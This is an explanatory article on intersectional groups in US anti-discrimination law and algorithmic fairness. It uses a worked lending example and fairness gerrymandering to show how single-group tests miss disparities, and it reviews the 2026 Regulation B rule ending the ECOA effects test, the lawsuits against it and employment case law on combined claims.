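# Intersectional protected groups in anti-discrimination law and algorithmic fairness: the case of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act

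## How a lender can pass every single-group test and still disadvantage a combination

Anti-discrimination statutes in the United States list certain traits, such as race, sex, religion and age, and forbid employers, landlords or lenders to treat people worse because of them. The main statute for lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Each trait it lists is a protected characteristic, or a "prohibited basis" in Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act.

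People hold several protected characteristics at once. A lender's decisions can look acceptable for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole even if the lender turns away Black women far more often than anyone else. Lenders use credit models, which are statistical models that estimate from an applicant's file how likely the applicant is to repay. Most routine checks of these models compare only single-characteristic groups, whose members share one protected trait, such as all women. These checks can miss a disadvantage to an intersectional group, whose members share a combination of protected traits, such as Black women.

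### The basic terms

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. It happens when a loan officer asks Black applicants for a larger deposit than white applicants with the same income and credit history, or when a bank's model subtracts points from applicants because they are women.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose a bank refuses every mortgage under $100,000. The rule does not mention race, but if Black buyers tend to buy cheaper houses, it will exclude them more often, and the bank then needs a good enough reason for it. Credit lawyers call this the "effects test".

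The idea developed in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, though neither had much to do with job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how such a claim now works under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm. In a credit case, the dispute would be over whether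 the $100,000 minimum serves a real business purpose and whether, say, a flat fee on small loans would serve it as well.

Computer scientists approach the same problem with fairness constraints, which are mathematical conditions on a model's outcomes across groups. A developer can impose a constraint while training the model or check afterwards whether the model meets it. For example, a constraint might require that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points.

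The simplest such condition is statistical parity, which requires equal rates of the favourable outcome across groups. If the lender approves 65% of men, it must approve 65% of women. The usual objection is that groups may differ in income, debt or repayment history, so a lender who judges every file correctly will still approve them at different rates. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) reply in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that such differences in measured risk often result from earlier unfairness, which a model trained on them passes on. They conclude that parity is typically desirable, except where a legitimate factor explains the gap. Whichever view is right, a gap in approval rates is a reason for the lender to look further.

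The conventional test for whether a gap in approval rates is large enough to raise concern is the four-fifths ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest group's. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, for example, the ratio is 0.71. The 0.8 threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the guidelines in 1978 jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor.

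The four-fifths rule applies to employment. Under the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps may count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not if they rest on small numbers. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the ratio as the point at which an outcome is biased under US law, a much stronger claim than the text supports. The rule refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations.

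The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions to avoid liability. The Office of Personnel Management then struck references to them from the rules for federal hiring. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date. Lenders only borrowed the ratio as a rule of thumb, and they can still calculate it without the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also still allows statistics as one piece of evidence from which to infer intentional discrimination.

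### One lender, four cells

Take an invented lender with 10,000 applicants and, to keep things manageable, two characteristics with two values each. That makes four cells, a cell being an intersectional group defined by one value of every characteristic under consideration. The lender's approvals look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 2,560 of 4,000 (64%) | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) | 5,360 of 8,000 (67%) |
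| **Black** | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| **Both races** | 3,280 of 5,000 (65.6%) | 3,280 of 5,000 (65.6%) | 6,560 of 10,000 (65.6%) |

The bottom row shows approval rates by sex. The lender approves 65.6% of men and 65.6% of women, which is exact statistical parity. The right-hand column shows approval rates by race, which are 60% for Black applicants and 67% for white applicants. The seven-point gap fails parity, but the four-fifths ratio is 60 ÷ 67, or 0.90, well above the 0.80 warning line, so the lender has nothing to explain under the conventional tests.

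Among the four combinations of race and sex, Black men have the highest approval rate, at 72%, and Black women have the lowest, at 48%. The ratio between those rates is 0.67. Black women also fall below the 0.8 threshold when compared with white women (0.69) and white men (0.75). The guidelines' caveats about small numbers don't help the lender here, because with 1,000 people in each of the two Black groups, the 24-point gap is about eleven times its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance. To bring Black women up to four-fifths of the Black men's rate, the lender would have to approve 576 of them instead of 480.

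The table doesn't prove discrimination, because it leaves out incomes and credit histories, which a full inquiry would need. But a lender who looked only at the totals would have seen no reason to start one.

The approval rate for a single-characteristic group is a weighted average of the rates for its cells, so a high rate in a large cell can hide a low rate in a small one. White women make up four-fifths of the women who apply to this lender, so the women's rate is 0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 48%, or 65.6%. If the numbers in the other cells stayed the same, the lender could refuse every Black woman and still pass the four-fifths test on sex, because it would approve 56% of women overall, for a ratio of 0.85 against men.

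The race comparison is more sensitive to how the lender treats Black women, since they are half of all Black applicants, but good treatment of Black men can offset bad treatment of Black women. Suppose the lender shifts 100 approvals from Black women to Black men and 100 from white men to white women. It still approves 3,280 men, 3,280 women, 1,200 Black applicants and 5,360 white applicants, so every total in the table stays the same. But the approval rate for Black women falls from 48% to 38%, while the rate for Black men rises from 72% to 82%.

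The lender can repeat the swap until it approves all 1,000 Black men and only 200 of the 1,000 Black women, a ratio of 0.20. A report that breaks results down separately by sex and by race would show the same figures as before.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, push the swap to its limit. Their example has a population split evenly by race and by sex, so that each of the four cells holds a quarter of the people. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts cases into yes and no, says yes to Black men and white women and no to everyone else. In credit terms:

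- The lender approves half of all men (the Black ones) and half of all women (the white ones).
- It approves half of all Black applicants (the men) and half of all white applicants (the women).
- It approves no Black women and no white men at all.

The lender has perfect parity on each characteristic separately, with a four-fifths ratio of 1.0, but the largest possible violation of parity when the characteristics are combined.

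Kearns and colleagues show that a lender can miss this disparity even if it compares error rates instead of approval rates, such as the share of future defaulters who get loans. If half the applicants in every combination of race and sex would repay and half would default, the lender wrongly approves half of the future defaulters among men, among women, and within each race. But it wrongly approves all of them among Black men and none among Black women. The lender misses this because it compares too few groups, whichever rate it uses.

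Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one side's votes count for less. Here the boundaries are between the groups someone chose to check, and people who belong to a combination of those groups can be disadvantaged even when each group looks well treated on its own.

A lender could disadvantage a combination of groups on purpose, as the word "gerrymandering" suggests, but Kearns and colleagues say the effect can be "intentional or inadvertent". The inadvertent kind is probably the bigger worry for a lender acting in good faith. For example, a town's main employer might for decades have hired Black men for the factory floor and white women for the office, but hardly any Black women. A credit model that rewards long service with one employer would then score the first two groups well and Black women badly, even if nobody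 at the lender had thought about race or sex.

Fairness constraints can add to the problem. A developer might train a model to be as accurate as possible while approving men and women at equal rates. Each extra approval of a woman counts equally toward that condition, whichever woman gets it. If the data make white women look like safer borrowers, the extra approvals will tend to go to them. The gap between men and women closes, but Black women may be no better off than before.

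Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets. Gohar and Cheng cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender, which found larger disparities in accuracy for Black women than for women or Black people as a whole. Guessing gender is very different from lending, so the study doesn't show how often lenders produce results like those in the table above, but it does show that a model can produce such disparities without anyone designing it to.

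### Where the word "intersectionality" comes from

Computer scientists took the word "intersectionality" from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), an article about how American courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics dealt with Black women. Foulds and colleagues note that the ideas are much older than the word. Later writers extended the term beyond race and sex to nationality, sexual orientation, disability and social class.

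Crenshaw criticized what she called the "single-axis framework", the habit of thinking about discrimination along one characteristic at a time. She argued that it leads people to treat the most advantaged members of each group as typical of the whole group, so they think of race discrimination as something that happens to Black men and sex discrimination as something that happens to white women. She cited the everyday phrase "Blacks and women" as an example, since people who use it often don't have Black women in mind under either word. The lender's table has a similar problem, because white women make up four-fifths of the applicants counted in the "women's" approval rate.

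Crenshaw argued that the law protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of Black men or of white women. Her first example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued a company that had hired women for years but had hired no Black women before 1964.

She also made a stronger claim, that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". On this view, adding the disadvantage of being Black to the disadvantage of being a woman does not show how Black women fare. At the invented lender, for example, the approval rate for Black men is eight points higher than for other men, while the rate for Black women is 22 points lower than for other women. No single figure for "the effect of race" describes both differences. Crenshaw therefore wanted people to rethink the existing categories, starting from those who face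 more than one kind of disadvantage, rather than just add Black women to the list.

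## What the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects and how its reach changed in 2026

The invented lender approves 48% of Black women and 72% of Black men. Whether it can be liable for that gap depends on which characteristics the law lists and whether the law covers neutral rules that have unequal effects or only intentional discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's list of characteristics dates from 1976. In 2026, federal regulators reversed a position of almost fifty years and declared that the Act does not cover neutral rules unless the lender intends to discriminate. Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the change in court.

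### The characteristics on the list

The 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status. Congress was responding to the way lenders treated women, for example by refusing a married woman credit in her own name. In 1976 it reenacted the whole Act with a much longer list. Section 701(a) now protects applicants in "any aspect of a credit transaction". A creditor may not discriminate against them:

- on the basis of sex, marital status, race, color, religion, national origin or age (as long as the applicant is legally able to sign a contract);
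- because some or all of the applicant's income comes from public assistance;
- because the applicant has in good faith used a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, for example by disputing an error in a credit report.

"Any aspect" includes approval, the interest rate and other terms, and the Act applies to both consumer and business loans. Its list of protected characteristics does not include disability or having children.

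Before 1976, the Act covered sex and marital status but not race, so it gave no basis for a claim that combined race and sex. A woman turned away by a bank in 1975 could complain under the Act that the bank had discriminated against her as a married woman, but not as a Black woman. If she wanted a mortgage, she could try the Fair Housing Act, which had covered race since 1968 and sex since 1974, but that law did not cover credit cards.

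### Who writes and enforces Regulation B

Congress left the details to regulators. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B and was responsible for it until 2011, when the Dodd-Frank Act transferred that responsibility to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Bureau reissued the Board's text with only technical changes. The Board still makes the rules for many car dealers in its own version of the regulation.

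Several agencies share enforcement. The Bureau and the bank regulators each supervise the lenders in their jurisdiction, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against car dealers. Since 1991 the agencies have had to refer a lender to the Justice Department if they believe it has a pattern or practice of illegally denying or discouraging applications. Applicants can also sue on their own behalf and may win punitive damages. They can still try to bring a type of case that a federal agency has stopped bringing.

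### How the effects test entered credit law

The Act doesn't mention disparate impact by name. The Board added the idea to Regulation B in a footnote in January 1977, after concluding from committee reports on the 1976 amendments that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit. The Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could consider how a lender's practices affected applicants, not only why the lender had adopted them. It named two employment cases as guides, *Griggs* and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), especially on who has to prove what.

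In 1985 the Board adopted an official comment explaining the test. The steps were much like those of a Title VII claim, and the lender could defend its practice by citing a "legitimate business need".

Suppose the invented lender's model gives points for years with the same employer, and that these points explain most of the low approval rate for Black women. Under the effects test, an applicant would identify the practice and show the gap it causes. The lender would answer that long service predicts repayment. The applicant might reply that a record of paying rent on time predicts repayment just as well and leaves a smaller gap. Nobody would have to prove that the lender wanted to keep Black women out. (The example takes for granted that a court would treat Black women as a group in their own right.)

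This remained the federal position for decades. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies, including the FTC, jointly accepted that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, as the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* recounts. NCLC is an advocacy group whose lawyers are now helping to challenge the 2026 rule.

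### The Bureau's argument for dropping the test

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21.

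The Bureau starts from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. According to the Court, an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. A home can become unavailable to people without anyone intending it, so the Court read those words as referring to effects. Title VII has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect".

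The Bureau finds no similar wording in the credit Act. Section 701(a) forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, and the Bureau concludes that these words do not refer to effects. It compares the Act with the federal law on age discrimination in employment. One clause of that law forbids discrimination because of age, while another includes the "adversely affect" wording. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court justices who concluded that the law covers disparate impact relied only on the clause with the "adversely affect" wording.

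*Inclusive Communities* also poses a problem for the Bureau because the Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, section 805(a), covers disparate impact. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and other traits, but has no wording about effects. The Bureau replies that the Act has such wording nearby, and that section 805 also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected traits. That exemption would be unnecessary if only intentional discrimination were illegal.

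The exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, don't imply that an effects test exists, because without them a lender might be liable for disparate treatment. One exemption lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, for example, and another lets it ask about marital status for certain purposes.

The Bureau believes the committee reports cannot make up for what is missing from the Act's text. It also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to think about race and sex when they design their policies, which it considers contrary to the Act's purposes and, for race, possibly unconstitutional.

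Under the new § 1002.6(a), the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" when deciding whether a lender has discriminated. The one exception, kept in the new comment 6(a)-2, is that a neutral criterion is still illegal if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. A lender that rejects applicants from certain ZIP codes to avoid Black customers therefore still breaks the law, but under the new text it may reject the same ZIP codes because loans there default more often, regardless of how many Black applicants it turns away. The invented lender could keep its points for long service unless someone proved that it chose them to help or hurt a protected group.

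Some commenters asked the Bureau to declare that statistical gaps alone can't prove disparate treatment. It declined and left that question to the courts. The same rule narrows special purpose credit programs, which the Act allows lenders to limit to people with a demonstrated need.

### The case against the rule

The opponents' best argument rests on section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has held covers disparate impact. Its wording on home loans is close to what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act says about all loans. It would be odd if "discriminate" included unintended effects when a bank grants a mortgage but not when it grants a car loan. The Bureau's answer depends on the neighboring provisions, and the Court explained this part of its decision so briefly that either side could be right.

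The opponents' other arguments from the text are weaker. Some commenters argued that "on the basis of", which section 701(a) uses for race and sex, must be broader than "because", which it uses for public assistance and the use of credit rights. The Bureau attributes the difference to grammar, which seems more likely. Others cited the section on punitive damages, under which a court considers how far the lender's violation was intentional, and argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The Bureau replies that there are degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that the Act also imposes paperwork duties, such as sending notices to rejected applicants, which a lender can easily breach by accident.

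The rule's opponents have the stronger argument on legislative history. Congress reenacted the words "discriminate" and "on the basis of" in 1976, after its committees had explained that *Griggs* should guide the courts. That weakens the objection from the rule's supporters that the committee reports came after Congress first chose those words in 1974.

Commenters also noted that an early draft of the 1974 Act defined "discriminate" as making "any invidious distinction". The subcommittee dropped the definition after a witness cited *Griggs* and warned that "invidious" might suggest a need to prove intent. In 1995 and 1997 Congress also rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, though failed bills are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

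A judge who finds the statute's text clear will give this history little weight, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that clear text prevails over committee reports. The opponents therefore have to persuade a court that "discriminate" is ambiguous before they can use the history, which is their stronger evidence. Their main argument for ambiguity relies on section 805(a).

Several commenters claimed that the courts recognize disparate-impact claims under the Act, but few federal appeals courts have decided the question. The Bureau counts two that accepted such claims, the Ninth Circuit in 1982 and the Fifth Circuit in 1987. The Supreme Court later vacated the Fifth Circuit's decision on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that such claims exist without deciding the point. The Bureau complains that none of these courts analyzed the Act's text with much care, and that seems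 fair.

Another, practical objection is that intent is hard to prove, and many commenters thought automated credit models would make it harder. If the invented lender's model learned from old loan files that long service predicts repayment, there may be no human decision about race or sex for an applicant to uncover. The Bureau replies that Congress chose to require intent when it wrote the Act, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to extend credit to more people.

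### The lawsuits and the other federal agencies

On May 27, 2026, the nonprofits National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy and two fair lending consultancies sued the Bureau in federal court in Washington. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act, and invalid in any case because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed. Relman Colfax (2026), the law firm representing them, adds procedural complaints, including that the Bureau skipped an analysis of the effects on small businesses and gave commenters too little time to gather data.

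The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are working under the new text. The Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial and will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually, and the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

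A second suit followed on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, represented by the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC. The plaintiffs challenge the end of the effects test, the new limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Because the two cases are in different circuits, the courts could reach opposite results. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

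Even if the rule survives, an applicant can still argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, but the applicant would have to persuade a court that the Bureau is wrong. The Act also protects lenders who follow the Bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down. A lender that stopped checking for disparate impact in July 2026 would probably use that defense.

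Other parts of the federal government have sided with the Bureau. On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. In August, the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* committed the agency to bringing no more disparate-impact cases under any law. The statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies". It also claims that no appeals court has ever accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, which contradicts the Bureau's count of two.

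The commissioners approved the policy 2–0. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations from past settlements with two car-dealer groups and a person formerly associated with a third. The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases, and the policy does not override other federal laws or state laws.

### Home loans and state law

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. The Act applies to loans for buying, improving or maintaining a home, and to other loans that use a home as collateral. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Act, has moved away from disparate-impact cases. NCLC (2026) reports that the department's September 2025 guidance gave priority to intentional discrimination. The department also withdrew its earlier guidance on proving disparate impact, and in January 2026 it proposed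 repealing its disparate-impact regulation. But it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision, and borrowers can bring their own cases.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main alternative is state law. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover disparate impact. New Jersey's statutes do, and Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* explains that the state's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on December 15, 2025, covering lending, housing, employment and other areas. The rules codify existing New Jersey case law, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has challenged them.

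Other states are moving in different directions. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a trade association of consumer lenders, lists Illinois and New Jersey as states that have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability and notes that a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law.

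On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that they intend to keep enforcing these protections. The guidance creates no new law, but it is a sign to lenders that state attorneys general are likely to bring the next case. One state attorney general has already reached a settlement with a student lender after alleging that its AI underwriting had a disparate impact. In light of that settlement, Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* advises lenders to keep managing disparate impact risk and avoid abrupt changes to their fair lending policies.

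### Which group comparisons still matter

All the laws in this table forbid a lender to treat someone worse on purpose because of a listed characteristic. They differ on neutral rules:

| Law | Loans covered | Characteristics | Can a neutral rule be illegal without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public-assistance income, use of consumer credit rights | Not under Regulation B since July 21, 2026; the courts may disagree |
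| Fair Housing Act | Home loans and loans secured on a home | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability, familial status (having children) | Yes, without adequate justification |
| State law | Varies | Varies; some states list more than the Act | In some states, including New Jersey |

If the invented lender makes mortgages, the gap between 48% and 72% could still start a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. If it makes car loans in New Jersey, the same gap could lead to a claim under state law. If it makes car loans in a state with no disparate-impact law, the gap matters mainly as evidence of intent. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that disparate impacts "may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination", but whoever brings the claim would still have to prove intent.

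The lender can't settle that question by showing that it never asked about race, because it might have used a proxy. But keeping a model after learning that it approves fewer Black women does not by itself prove that the lender wanted that result. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that officials chose a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

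Protection also depends on which characteristics are combined. Both federal laws cover race and sex, so a mortgage lender has reason to compare Black women with other applicants under either one. Only the credit Act covers age. If a neutral mortgage rule shuts out older women in particular, the Fair Housing Act covers their sex but not their age, while the credit Act, as the Bureau now reads it, covers both but only if the lender discriminated on purpose. For single mothers, the credit Act covers marital status and the Fair Housing Act covers having children, but neither covers both.

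A lender that operates nationally will probably find it easier to keep the same checks for all its lending than to apply them only to some products and in some states. Even some commenters who supported the Bureau's rule expected lenders to keep examining their neutral policies, because other laws still require it.

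## Whether the law protects a combination as such

The hypothetical lender approves men and women at the same rate, so a Black woman who sues it for sex discrimination has no gap in approval rates to cite if the court compares all women with all men. If she sues for race discrimination, she can cite a seven-point gap. She can cite the 24-point gap between Black women and Black men only if the court lets her treat Black women as a separate group.

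The text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not settle whether the law protects a combination of characteristics as such, and few credit cases address the question. Most of the reasoning comes from employment cases under Title VII, which courts often consult when they interpret the Act.

### The employment cases

The earliest well-known case is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Before 1970, General Motors had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, at its St. Louis plant. It hired 137 in 1973, and by the end of that year 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers there were Black women. When a recession followed, the company laid off the newest workers first under its union agreement, and every Black woman in production lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority rule carried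 forward the company's earlier refusal to hire them.

The trial judge would not let them sue as Black women. He found no earlier decision that treated Black women as a protected class, and he thought that combining two legal claims would create a "super-remedy" Congress had not intended. He also worried about new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He therefore considered the sex and race claims separately. The sex claim failed, partly because General Motors had hired women for years, and he told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim in another lawsuit already pending against the company.

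The judge feared that Black women would end up with "greater standing" than Black men. But the plaintiffs weren't asking for more than a Black man could get. They wanted a remedy for a harm that neither Black men nor white women had suffered. His other worry, about the number of protected groups, is harder to dismiss, and another judge took it up ten years later.

The Eighth Circuit left the question open on appeal in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). The judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to the trial judge's reasoning. They upheld part of his decision on other grounds, because the Supreme Court had just ruled in two other cases that genuine seniority systems are lawful even if they prolong the effects of past discrimination. *Lam's Legacy*, a California Law Review article on the later cases, counts the Eighth Circuit as opposing combined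 claims, which is more than the opinion supports.

Three years later, the Fifth Circuit accepted such a claim in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a Texas nonprofit. Each job went to a man or a non-Black woman. The trial court looked at race and sex separately. The man promoted over her in 1974 was Black, which undercut the race claim, and women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts, which undercut the sex claim. The Fifth Circuit agreed that she had not proved race discrimination, but it sent the sex claim back for better findings and told the trial court to consider race and sex together.

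The judges gave several reasons. Title VII lists "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and they read the "or" as covering any or all of the characteristics. The House of Representatives had also rejected an amendment to insert "solely" before "sex". And if Black men and white women counted as members of the same class as Black women, an employer that discriminated only against Black women could always point to its good treatment of the other two groups.

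The Fifth Circuit's last argument came from the "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer mistreats women who have some additional characteristic. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with preschool children but hired men who had them. The Supreme Court held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women and another for men. Lower courts then struck down rules against married women and single women who became pregnant. The Fifth Circuit thought it "beyond belief" that the law would protect those women but not Black women, since race, unlike having small children, is a characteristic that Title VII lists.

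Under the resulting rule, an employer's good treatment of Black men and white women cannot count as evidence that it treated a Black woman fairly, because both groups are outside her class.

In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this rule but restricted it. Rosabelle Judge, a Black woman, worked on equal employment for the US Army in Germany. A panel declined to rate her "highly qualified" for promotion. It had given that rating to six of the nine eligible Black men and all three eligible white women, so a claim based on race alone or sex alone would have failed. The court let her proceed as a Black woman, but it feared that protecting every possible combination would turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". It therefore allowed plaintiffs to combine no more than two protected characteristics, which would exclude a claim brought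 as a Black Catholic woman.

Judge lost anyway. She had a low mark in one category, and nobody with a mark that low had received the top rating.

The limit of two is hard to defend. If "or" means "any or all", it also covers combinations of more than two characteristics. The court also answered its own concern a few lines later, noting that recognizing a subgroup does not change what an employer has to prove. An employer with a legitimate reason for its decision can give the same reason to a member of any combination.

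The Ninth Circuit's *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994) went further than *Jefferies*. Maivân Clech Lâm, a woman of French and Vietnamese parentage, applied to direct a program in Pacific and Asian law. After a senior professor campaigned against her, the faculty canceled the search. The trial court ruled for the university without a trial because the hiring committee had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed and ordered a trial on that search, but upheld the judgment for the university on a second search.

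According to *Lam's Legacy*, the judges objected to treating racism and sexism as separate elements open to "almost mathematical treatment". They reasoned that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share, so an employer can discriminate against Asian women without discriminating against Asian men or white women. They cited Crenshaw's 1989 article to argue that splitting a person's identity in two misrepresents her experience.

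The judges also explained that an employer can't defend itself against a Black woman's claim by showing that it treats Black men well, but she can use evidence that it treats Black men badly. This is because hostility toward Black men makes hostility toward a Black woman more likely, while good treatment of Black men doesn't rule it out.

In a footnote in *Lam*, the Ninth Circuit considered national origin as well as race and sex, so it evidently did not accept the two-characteristic limit. Trial courts in the circuit have since allowed a Kenyan woman to combine race, national origin and sex, and two Yemeni Muslim cruise-ship workers to combine national origin and religion. One applied *Lam* to the claim of a Black man over 40 whose coworkers insulted him about his race and his age. But *Lam's Legacy* found that other courts in the circuit still split combined claims into separate ones, especially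 when the characteristics come from different statutes.

In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), the Tenth Circuit had to decide whether a claim could combine characteristics protected by different statutes. Former casino workers in Colorado claimed that the company had dismissed them because of their age and sex. Title VII covers sex, but a separate law covers age discrimination in employment. King (2021) explains in *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* that many trial courts had refused to combine the two for that reason. The Tenth Circuit was the first appeals court to allow such a claim.

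The Tenth Circuit relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the Supreme Court had held a month earlier that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The Court's test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a woman for being attracted to women but would have kept a man attracted to women, her sex made the difference. It doesn't matter that something else also contributed, or that the employer treats women as a whole no worse than men. The Tenth Circuit reasoned that an older woman therefore needs to show only that the employer would have treated an older man better.

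The court revived the casino workers' disparate-impact claim under Title VII but upheld the dismissal of their intentional-discrimination claim under that law. Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate-impact claims in credit.

### Three theories and the comparisons they require

These decisions rest on three different accounts of what the plaintiff is claiming.

On the first view, the combination is a protected class in its own right. *Jefferies* described Black women as a "distinct protected subgroup". A court would compare the invented lender's 48% approval rate for Black women with its 67.6% rate for the other 9,000 applicants.

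The second approach treats the claim as one protected trait plus another factor. A Black woman suing for sex discrimination would compare herself with Black men, because they share the added factor, race. If she sued for race discrimination with sex as the added factor, she would compare herself with white women. *Lam's Legacy* criticizes this approach for making race secondary, as if Black women were a special case of women. But the approach has an advantage when the added factor isn't on any list of protected traits, as with the mothers in *Phillips*.

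The third theory, from *Bostock*, needs no class or subgroup. The applicant asks whether the lender would have approved her if she had been a man, or white, with the rest of her file unchanged. Approval rates for Black men and white women are only a rough guide to the answer, because their incomes and credit histories may differ from hers.

*Testing One, Two, Three* (Kelley, 2019) proposes a fourth comparison for housing investigations, in which trained "testers" pose as renters to see how a landlord treats them. The baseline would be white, heterosexual men without disabilities or children, on the view that civil rights laws were meant to give everyone else the treatment these men already receive.

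| Approach | Black women (48%) compared with | Approval rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination as its own class | Everyone who is not a Black woman | 67.6% | 19.6 points | 0.71 |
| Sex plus race | Black men | 72% | 24 points | 0.67 |
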